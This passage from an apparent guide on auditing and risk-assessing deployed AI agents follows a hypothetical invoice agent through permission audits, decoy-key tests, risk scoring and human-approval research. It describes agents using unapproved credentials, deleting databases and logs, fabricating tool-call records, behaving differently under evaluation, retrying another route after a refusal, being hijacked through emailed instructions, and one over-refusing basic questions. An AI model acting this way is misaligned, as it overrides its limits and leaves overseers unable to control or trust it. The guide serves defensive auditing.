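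The test should include ordinary invoices and some that leave the agent stuck, such as one from a supplier missing from the vendor list. If the agent uses the decoy key, the path exists and this model will sometimes take it. A clean result is weaker evidence, because an agent that uses the key in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of never using it in 300 independent runs. At that rate, an agent that got stuck on 20 invoices a month would use the key two or three times a year.

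The agent may also recognise the test, and the six cyber agencies warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation. The decoys and test invoices should therefore look as much like real ones as possible. *PHANTOM* (2026) notes that a decoy key made from a template, with a generic username, can be correctly formatted and still look fake to a skilled attacker. Real credentials have names and settings that match the company's other systems. A company can also leave a few decoys in its live systems, where they may catch an agent or an intruder that the tests missed.

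### Why the agent's own answer is not evidence

An agent's answer about what it can access may be incomplete, even if it sounds authoritative, because the model normally has no information about group memberships or what an unused key opens. The invoice agent could accurately list its tool for reading the invoice folder, with no way to detect that its account can also write there.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) observes that a model can invent a record of tool calls, and that users have no reliable way to distinguish it from a real one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents running in OpenClaw, found that they did not reliably keep track of who could see which channel. An agent that misjudges who can read its messages can't reliably report where its data can go.

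An agent's answer about its own access can still provide a lead. The team should check any system it mentions that isn't in the drawing, as well as any claim that it has no access to the customer database.

### AgentRiskBOM

Companies with many agents need records that software can read and compare. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a company can tell whether it uses one with a known flaw. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, extend the idea to what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate. Their format has ten groups of fields:

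| Group | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Purpose, owner, version, live or test copy |
| Model | Provider and exact version |
| Prompts and policy | A fingerprint of the instructions, and who may change them |
| Tools | Each tool, its source, permissions, side effects and risk tier |
| Memory and data | Mailbox, folder and vendor list, with their sensitivity |
| Orchestration | Step limit, network access, ability to run programs |
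| Autonomy and authority | Creates drafts alone; a clerk releases payments |
| Links to other agents | None |
| Audit | Which prompts, tool calls and approvals the logs contain |
| Provenance | When and how somebody produced the record |

A field can also contain "unknown", which distinguishes an unchecked item from one that doesn't apply. A separate program compares two versions of a record and reports changes such as a new tool, broader permissions or disabled logging. A company could run it before each release and hold back any release that gives an agent more authority until someone has reviewed the change.

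Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the records, up to three per agent. The program found and correctly classified all 33. This shows that software can reliably compare two structured files, but not that it would detect a change nobody declared. The build-server key wouldn't have appeared in the invoice agent's record, because nobody knew the agent could read it. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

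They also measured what share of their risk categories each kind of record made visible. Their own format covered 100%, compared with 10.5% for a software bill of materials and 20.9% for a bill of materials designed for AI models. The comparison is somewhat circular, since they designed their format to include the fields for those categories and the older formats serve other purposes.

The format also produces a risk score, which Dutta and Moharir checked against a second formula with different weights. The two rankings of the 13 agents had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. But on a five-level scale from low to critical, the two formulas agreed on only six of the 13 agents (46%).

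These results are compatible, because two formulas can rank agents similarly even if one gives consistently higher scores that push many agents into a different label. The 46% match is still weak, because the main formula put 12 of the 13 agents under just two labels, so a fair number of matches could be luck. The correlation is also uncertain. If the 13 agents were a random sample, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The same two researchers designed both formulas, so agreement between the formulas wouldn't prove that either is right. A company could reasonably use such a score to decide which agent to examine first, but it shouldn't let an agent skip review because its label is "moderate".

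### Authority drift and when to audit again

Authority drift, meaning unreviewed change in what a deployed agent can or may do, often happens gradually. Microsoft (2026) describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they grant it write access, usually more than necessary, and nobody revisits the role. Temporary access with no expiry date tends to become permanent in the same way.

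Drift can happen even if nobody changes the agent's settings. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes permissions that remain available after the conditions behind them have changed, although the user has granted nothing more. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "authorization drift" for a different problem, in which an agent exceeds its limits within one task through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

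Several kinds of change should trigger a new audit, or at least part of one:

| Change | Example with the invoice agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a larger token limit | The vendor replaces the model | Capability and propensity tests |
| New instructions or harness rules | Small drafts no longer need a clerk's approval | Comparison with need, and both tests |
| New tool, or a connector update that adds one | The agent can now edit the vendor list | Effective permissions, paths and both tests |
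| New rights for the agent or one of its groups | A finance group gains access to payroll | Effective permissions, credential search and paths |
| New data source, or memory that lasts between runs | The agent starts keeping notes on suppliers | Credential search and paths |
| Another agent or service uses its output | A second agent releases payments | Shared services and paths |
| New purpose, users or owner | Staff can now ask it about invoices | The whole audit |
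| An incident at the company or a supplier | Somebody steals a connector's tokens | Credentials and paths |

Companies can easily overlook a new model version. Okta's *Phishing the agent* describes tests of the same agent software, OpenClaw, on different models. Some agents revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files. Others were very cautious, and one refused to answer basic questions. Where the vendor allows it, a company should keep the agent on an exact model version so that the model can't change unnoticed.

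A company also has to choose how sensitive its triggers are. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares several rules for deciding whether an old approval still applies. If any change to the agent cancels the approval, the company catches every change but has to deal with many harmless ones. If only a change to the list of tools cancels it, the company misses changes to delegation and to the controls that enforce the agent's limits. The table above is a compromise between these two rules. A company could compare structured records automatically every night and call in a person only for the changes listed in the table.

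### What an audit can't find

An audit covers the access that systems are supposed to allow, so it can't list paths through undiscovered software flaws. A review of Copilot's permissions would not have revealed EchoLeak, for example. Goel's analysis of agents' access also excludes such flaws. Blocking unnecessary network traffic helps, because an agent can't exploit a flaw in a server it can't contact.

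According to OpenAI's guide, parts of the infrastructure behind an agent may be opaque to the company using it. The guide recommends asking suppliers what evidence they can provide, including past security audits. Such evidence is useful, but the supplier chooses what it covers, and it may include little about the customer's own settings.

The drawing also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a new credential lands somewhere the invoice agent can read once every 60 days on average, at random. The chance that the drawing is still complete after t days is then:

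P(complete) = e^(−t/60)

If an agent gains access to a new credential at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance that the last audit is still complete is 61% after 30 days and 22% after 90. The 60-day figure is only an illustration, but a company can estimate its own from repeated scans. An engineer saving another script in a folder the agent can read would not trigger a new audit. The credential search is the easiest part of the audit to automate, so it makes sense to run it daily and repeat the full audit after any of the listed changes and on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter.

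## Turning an audit into a risk assessment

The audit found that the invoice agent could reach seven systems, three of which nobody had approved. To decide which path to close first, and whether to run the agent at all, the company still has to judge how bad the harm from each path could be and how likely it is. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to weigh these risks against the benefits and notes that a fixed workflow may suit some tasks better than an agent.

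### Six factors

A scale from 1 to 3 is enough to start with. The cut-offs below are suggestions, and a bank would probably set them lower than a furniture shop would.

| Factor | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible damage | An inconvenience | A loss one department can absorb | A loss that threatens the business, or serious harm to outsiders |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it fully within a day | Staff can undo only part of it, or only slowly or at high cost | Nobody can undo it |
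| Exposure to untrusted content | The agent reads only what trusted staff write | It also reads material from known outsiders | Anyone can put text in front of it |
| Degree of autonomy | A person approves every action that changes anything | A person approves some of these actions | Nobody approves them beforehand |
| Volume of runs | Fewer than 10 a month | 10 to 1,000 a month | More than 1,000 a month |
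| Time to detection | Within a day | Within a month | Longer, or never |

The worst credible damage is the largest loss that a path found in the audit could lead to without several unlikely things going wrong together.

Reversibility depends on the action as well as the system. A company can restore a deleted customer record from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a record to an outsider. IMDA adds that a change is hard to reverse if it creates obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale. Some actions are reversible only for a while. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, helps only customers who notice a deletion within that time.

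Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, rate autonomy on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (minimal human involvement). The invoice agent is at level 3 because it uses tools but needs a person's approval. They recommend levels 2 to 4 for small and medium-sized companies. They consider invoice checking a suitable job for an agent, but advise against starting with high-value payments made without approval. Their position paper has no field data of its own, but the advice is sensible. Agents with similar tools can pose very different risks if only one is supervised, according to a publication by the software security foundation OWASP, as reported in VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*.

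A single autonomy level for the whole agent can be misleading, however. A clerk approves every payment the invoice agent drafts, but the agent could use the build-server key without anyone's approval. The company therefore has to score autonomy separately for each path.

Time to detection determines how long a recurring error keeps costing money. If an agent completes r runs a day, a share p of them go wrong, each error costs L, and t days pass before anyone notices, then:

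Expected loss before detection = r × p × L × t

With 20 invoices per working day, a 1% error rate and £500 per error, a company that notices after one day loses £100 on average. If it notices only at the monthly reconciliation, 20 working days later, it loses £2,000.

A company can measure its time to detection by having an engineer use the agent's account to make a harmless request it should never make, then timing how long it takes for someone to call. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists checking that monitoring works as one of ten voluntary practices. The three US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but say it may also apply to deployers.

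IMDA's list of risk factors omits the number of runs and the time to detection, although IMDA warns elsewhere about the speed and volume of agents' decisions. A company might want to add two other factors from that list, the complexity of the task and whether an outside party runs the agent.

### Small failure rates over many runs

The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also works for an agent's own mistakes, with p as the chance that a run fails. Suppose the invoice agent makes a serious error in 0.05% of runs, or one in 2,000. The chance of seeing at least one such error in a pilot of 100 invoices is only about 5%. At 400 invoices a month, the agent completes 2,000 runs in five months, which raises the chance to 63%. A company with ten similar agents would reach 2,000 runs in two weeks.

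This is why volume belongs among the risk factors. One serious error in 2,000 might be a good record for a clerk. It might also be acceptable if the error is an overpayment that the supplier will refund, but not if it is a deleted database, which the company can't accept even once.

### What a clean pilot can show

The company doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a pilot. If n runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one at which a clean pilot would happen only 5% of the time:

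(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, the next 2,000 runs would include about 20 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the pilot is too small to show that. Bringing the limit down to 0.05% would take 6,000 clean runs, or fifteen months of invoices, and a new model version would restart the count. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit only to about 1.6%, so the company should care more about what caused the failure than about the change in the limit.

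These limits assume that runs are independent, but all the agent's runs share a model, a set of instructions and a vendor list. If a supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent may misread every invoice from that supplier. The pilot's 300 invoices might come from 40 suppliers, or 7.5 each. With m invoices per supplier and a correlation of ρ between results for the same supplier, the pilot is worth only as much as this many independent runs:

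n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 invoices provide as much information as about 71 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4%. If each supplier's invoices all succeed or fail together, the pilot provides as much information as 40 independent runs, and the limit is about 7%.

A clean record is also more likely, and less reassuring, when failures come in batches. If the average rate is still one in 2,000 but errors come 20 at a time, the chance of seeing any error in 2,000 runs falls from 63% to about 5%, but any error that does occur comes with 19 others. Runs can also influence each other directly, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating.

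A pilot also measures the failure rate only for the invoices it contains. If they all come from friendly suppliers, the company learns almost nothing about attacks, because an attacker chooses the text most likely to work. The company needs separate attack tests.

Rare conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose the invoice agent gets stuck on 20 of its 400 invoices each month. A pilot of 300 ordinary invoices would include about 15 of these. Even if the agent handles all 15 correctly, its failure rate when stuck could still be as high as 18%, or 43 failures a year. The finance systems team could create 300 test invoices of the kind that get the agent stuck, instead of running a longer pilot to find more.

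### Scoring the invoice agent

The scores below use the worst path the agent had before the company cancelled the build-server key, and the worst path it has now.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible damage | 3: the customer database and its backups are gone | 2: the company overpays a known supplier |
| Reversibility | 3: there is no copy left to restore | 2: the supplier can refund the money, but may take weeks |
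| Exposure to untrusted content | 3: anyone can email the mailbox | 3: unchanged |
| Degree of autonomy | 3: nobody approves what the agent does through the build server | 1: a clerk releases every payment |
| Volume of runs | 2: about 400 a month | 2: unchanged |
| Time to detection | 3: nobody checks whether the build server's jobs came from the agent | 2: the monthly reconciliation should find what the clerk misses |
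| Total | 17 | 12 |

Access to the backup store makes the worst case much worse than access to the customer database alone. If the agent could delete only the database, the company could restore the previous night's copy and lose only a day's entries. That would score 2 for both damage and reversibility. But the build server also held a credential that could delete the backups, so a single mistake or attack could destroy both. PocketOS recovered its bookings because its hosting provider had separate backups that the deletion hadn't touched. The audit team was right to remove the credential's power to delete backups as well as cancelling the key, because the company should still be able to restore its data if another key to the build server turns up later.

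Backups don't help if somebody copies the customer database, so theft would score 3 for reversibility with or without them. A careful assessment has a separate set of scores for each kind of harm.

### Whether the scores are falsely precise

The total of 17 is a sum of six rough judgements, not a measurement. Adding the scores implies that the audit reduced the risk by 29%, from 17 to 12. Multiplying them implies a reduction of 90%, from 486 to 48, but there is no good reason to believe either percentage.

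Totals can also rank agents badly. An agent might delete old backups once a quarter, with an administrator approving each deletion and checking the result the same day, and read only what trusted staff write. It would score 3 for damage, 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else, a total of 10. The repaired invoice agent scores 12, even though one careless approval could let the backup agent delete every backup the company has. Dutta and Moharir's two scoring formulas had a similar weakness, since they agreed on the risk level of only six of 13 agents.

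Written scores are useful because the company has to decide anyway, and without them it will tend to follow whoever sounds most confident. Scores also make disagreements easier to find. If one reviewer gives reversibility a 1 and another gives it a 3, they probably have different actions in mind, and they can settle that in a short conversation. A company can get this benefit without relying on the total score. It can require that any path scoring 3 for both damage and reversibility be closed, unless someone senior enough to answer for the loss decides otherwise. It can also give any unknown factor a 3 until somebody has checked it.

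For frequent, modest losses, a cost range is more useful than a score. Suppose the invoice agent's error rate is between 0.05% and 1%. Over 4,800 invoices a year, it would produce between about 2 and 48 wrong drafts. If the clerk catches nine in ten and each missed error costs £1,000 to sort out, the yearly cost is between £240 and £4,800. If the agent saves £30,000 of clerks' time, even the top of that range doesn't change the decision. But if the clerk caught nothing, the cost could reach £48,000. The company should find out how many wrong drafts the clerk catches before it puts more effort into measuring the agent's error rate.

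Nobody has the data to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, but the company can calculate how likely it must be to justify the cost of preventing it. If losing the database and its backups would cost £2 million and closing the path costs £500 of an engineer's time, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 4,000. Few people who had seen the key in the script would think the chance was lower than that.

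IMDA describes a company that used coarse scores in this way. Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. It scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, and the scores determined how much the agent could do alone:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
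| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live software releases, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, which looks too generous. Withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone read in the meantime, and a reviewer may not look at the case for two weeks. Because there are only three tiers and the reasons are written down, an outsider can spot a questionable judgement like this in a minute or two.

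### OWASP, Singapore and NIST

OWASP (2025) publishes a list of ten security risks for agents. The edition labelled 2026 came out on 9 December 2025 and was still the latest in early December 2026. A deployer can use it as a checklist:

| OWASP risk | The invoice agent after its audit |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Exposed, because anyone can email it instructions |
| Tool misuse | It could draft payments for the wrong amount |
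| Identity and privilege abuse | Lower since the company cancelled the key |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Depends on the model's vendor and on each connector |
| Unexpected code execution | Possible while it keeps its tool for running programs |
| Memory and context poisoning | Possible if the harness shows it past drafts |
| Insecure communication between agents | Doesn't apply, because it works with no other agents |
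| Cascading failures | Limited, because a clerk releases each payment |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | The clerk may approve a convincing but wrong draft |
| Rogue agents | Unknown until the company tests how the model behaves when stuck |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) helps a team notice risks it has missed, but the ranking doesn't show how likely each risk is for a particular agent. The list also concentrates on security, so a plain mistake such as reading 1,450 as 14,500 doesn't fit neatly into any category. It illustrates most of the risks with real cases, including EchoLeak for goal hijack and Replit's deleted database for rogue agents. Classing the Replit case under rogue agents could lead a deployer to concentrate on the model's behaviour and overlook its access to the live database.

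Singapore's framework covers more of the assessment. It includes errors and unfair decisions as well as security problems, and it separates the factors that make harm worse from those that make it more likely. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends tracing how untrusted data moves through the system and threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker could take. IMDA accepts that some risk will remain after every precaution, and expects the company to decide explicitly whether it can tolerate that risk. IMDA doesn't prescribe a formula or a passing score, so two companies could follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

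NIST has published a lot about agents but has no finished set of controls for them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes proposed adaptations of NIST's main catalogue of security controls, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so anyone searching for NIST's work now needs both terms.) In the meantime, a deployer can use NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST listed as relevant guidance in its request for comments on agent security (Federal Register, 2026). Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that this framework doesn't list the risks specific to accounts and credentials.

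Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). They included Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding new rules. But Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that existing security practice needs adapting before it can deal with agents.

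NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, is probably its most practical recent publication for deployers. It criticises five habits: sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys, granting them broad access, running them under employees' local accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. The invoice agent's build-server key was a long-lived credential in a file that too many accounts could read. The post also warns that even an agent with tightly limited access may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access.

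A company could reasonably use Singapore's factors to assess an agent, OWASP's list to check for gaps, and NIST's existing controls to fix the problems it finds. All of this guidance is voluntary, as is the joint guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies.

### Who owns the risk

Several parties can affect what an agent does, and each can fix only some of the problems:

| Party | For the invoice agent | What it can change | What it can't fix |
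|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company that supplies the model | The model's behaviour and the timing of updates | A forgotten key in the customer's files |
| Builder | The finance systems team | Instructions, tools, harness and logs | A job that shouldn't have gone to an agent |
| Business owner | The head of accounts payable | The agent's purpose, its users and whether it continues | Flaws in the model |
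| User | The clerk | Whether a particular draft goes through | Access that she never sees |

IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent, and the people who oversee it, stay accountable for what it does. A company that builds its own agent has the builder's responsibilities too. Within the company, a risk's owner should have the authority to reduce it or stop the agent. The clerk has no such authority, so the company shouldn't treat her approval of the draft as acceptance of every risk behind it.

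The head of accounts payable can accept the risk of overpaying a supplier, because her department would bear the loss, but she can't accept the sales department's risk of losing the customer database. If an audit finds a path into another department's system, that department has to take part in deciding whether to accept the risk.

PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent that drafts internal reports. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether it is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the builders monitor changes to the model, and users check each draft before using it. This is PwC's own account in IMDA's framework, so it doesn't establish how well the arrangement works.

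When an outside vendor runs the agent, IMDA advises setting out security, performance and data protection duties in the contract, and reconsidering the deployment if gaps remain. A contract can shift some of the cost of a breach, but it can't make stolen data private again. Companies that had connected Salesloft's Drift to their customer records had data exposed even though the attackers got in through the vendor. The drug company MSD limits this risk by restricting agents that come with outside software to that vendor's own products, unless MSD decides otherwise.

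### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The most demanding duties on deployers concern "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an amendment this year postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older guides may still give the original date. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly bought time and considers its changes more cosmetic than real. A company that plans to use an agent in recruitment should therefore still prepare for the full set of duties.

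Other parts of the Act already apply. Its ban on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most circumstances, has applied since February 2025. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not defer them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Koch and Wellbrock also cite deployers' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The European Commission had proposed relaxing that duty in the amendment, so companies should check the final wording.

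The invoice agent isn't a high-risk use and doesn't correspond with suppliers, so the AI Act requires little of the company beyond making sure its staff know enough about AI. If the agent started answering suppliers' questions, the company might have to make sure the suppliers knew they were writing to an AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation matters more here. It requires appropriate security for personal data, so a forgotten key that opens the customer database could be a legal problem even if nobody ever uses it.

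A deployer can also take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts its own name on it. Mills reports that this happens when a company sells a third party's system under its own brand, modifies it substantially, or adapts it to a high-risk use. A company that bought a document-sorting agent and adapted it to rank job applicants could become responsible for much of what it expected the vendor to handle.

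*What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes the framework from Singapore's IMDA as a set of guidelines, but the country's Personal Data Protection Act is binding. The Act requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for the personal data they hold or control. An organisation has three days to notify the regulator once it concludes that a breach is serious enough to report. It has the same obligations for data that a vendor processes on its behalf as for data it processes itself, so a company still has these duties if it buys an agent instead of building one.

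## Limiting access and deciding how fast to expand it

Since the audit, the invoice agent has been able to reach only the four systems it needs, and a clerk releases every payment. The company still needs limits that work even if the agent goes wrong within those systems, and it must decide what would justify giving the agent more freedom.

### What each limit prevents

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
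|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Confusing the agent's actions with a person's, or cutting off five agents to stop one | The agent misuses its own access |
| Least privilege | A mistake or attack spreading to systems the task doesn't need | Harm in the systems it does need |
| Short-lived credentials | A forgotten key working months later | A thief uses the key at once |
| Network separation | The agent contacting other servers, even with a valid key | Data leaves through a permitted connection |
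| Spending and rate limits | One error repeating hundreds of times | Many losses just below the limit |
| Approval before consequential actions | Actions that a careful reader would recognise as wrong | The approver isn't reading carefully |
| Tested backups | Permanent loss of data | Disclosure of data, and payments already made |
| A way to stop the agent | Harm continuing after someone notices | Harm before anyone notices |

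A year-long key stolen at a random moment works for another six months on average, and a one-hour token for another half hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the build-server key had expired the day after the engineer renamed the scans, the copy in the invoice folder would have been harmless. Short lifetimes help much less if the agent can also read a long-lived secret that can be used to get new tokens.

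A spending limit puts a ceiling on losses that doesn't depend on how the model behaves:

Maximum loss = daily limit × working days until someone notices

With a limit of £1,000 a day, the most the company could lose before a monthly reconciliation is about £20,000. A weekly check reduces this to £5,000. The payment system has to enforce the limit, so that it also applies to anyone who steals the agent's credential. Rate limits work similarly. The invoice agent makes about 120 tool calls on a normal day, so a limit of 300 would leave room for busy days and still stop the agent if it got stuck in a loop.

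Network separation often means using a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can open or contact. In August 2026, Britain's NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxes for agents, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

PocketOS had a backup, but it was three months old. A company should regularly restore a backup to a spare machine and check how recent the data is and how long the restoration takes. The agent's account must not be able to delete the backups.

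The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Closing the agent's program may not be enough. Somebody also has to disable its account, cancel its tokens, halt its scheduled jobs and hold the drafts waiting for release. The finance systems team should practise and time this, including on a weekend. The clerks need to remember how to process invoices by hand, or the company will hesitate to stop the agent when it should.

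### Why approval weakens with habit

Approval can become less effective without anyone changing a setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of continuous work) compared with 5% for new users.

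Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary, though it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It argues against rules that require approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is reasonable for much of software development, where people can test code before releasing it. But watching helps only if there is time to intervene. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

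Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

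More recent figures are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. These figures are weak evidence of how well users catch dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence because every tester saw a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Employees working on their own projects might be more careful, but that doesn't explain why the testers' blocking rate fell during the session.

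A similar pattern appears over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents may have improved. The drop in comments fits either explanation, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. However, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

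Some users stop reviewing permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Users who stop reviewing might otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

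### Fewer approvals, with better information

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. As a rough illustration based on Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 requests and 5% among the next 50, or 11% on average. If software passed on only the ten riskiest requests and allowed the rest, the reviewer would catch 17% of the dangerous commands among those ten. This would catch more dangerous commands overall if the ten included more than about two-thirds of them (0.11 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.65). Both catch rates are still far too low for approval to be the only safeguard.

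A reviewer also needs information that the request may not contain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that requests show commands rather than their effects, and a routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more broadly that judging an action may require facts beyond the action itself. A draft payment of £1,450 to a known supplier looks fine until the clerk sees that the company paid the same invoice last week. Her screen should show the original invoice, recent payments to that supplier and anything unusual about the new payment.

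The system should block some actions outright instead of asking someone to approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for an agent, including some that required it to ask first. Under these rules, 148 actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. If nobody at the company should ever let the agent change a supplier's bank details, the system should refuse that change without asking.

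Refusing an agent's request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the intended limit. A harness could turn a refusal into a rule that also covers other ways of getting the same result.

A company can measure whether approval works by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. Suppose the finance systems team adds five wrong drafts a month, which the payment system will block if the clerk approves them. If she catches 27 of the 30 planted over six months, her catch rate is about 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 73% to 98%. The paper also suggests rotating reviewers and choosing approvers who don't benefit from approving. A clerk whose manager judges her by how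 many invoices she clears has an incentive to approve them.

Attackers may also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Showing reviewers the original invoice alongside the agent's summary offers some protection.

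### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance behind several of the recommendations above. It divides the security risks of agents into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or an attacker takes over its identity | The purchasing agent with broad access to finances and contracts |
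| Design and configuration | Insecure choices at set-up persist | A support agent keeps relying on old access decisions after an attacker compromises its scheduling tool |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider tells a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both |
| Structure | Connected agents and tools spread one another's errors | Agents pass an unclear task around until the system is overloaded, then accept invented results as true |
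| Accountability | Nobody can trace an outcome to its cause | Several agents approve a payment together, and scattered logs hide which one made the error |

The categories overlap. The patching agent could delete the logs only because the company had given it broad write access and let people outside the privileged IT group instruct it, so the example involves privilege as much as behaviour. Deployers can get more from the list by asking all five questions about each agent than by assigning each incident to one category.

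The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

The agencies recommend giving agents limited access and autonomy at first, then evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or withdraw that access and autonomy. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

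Taken literally, the low-risk rule would exclude the invoice agent, which reads confidential mail and helps to move money. It would also exclude most other useful office agents, because company mail and files are full of sensitive information. Yet the same document recommends controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both human approval and agreement between several agents, and notes that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than the document advises.

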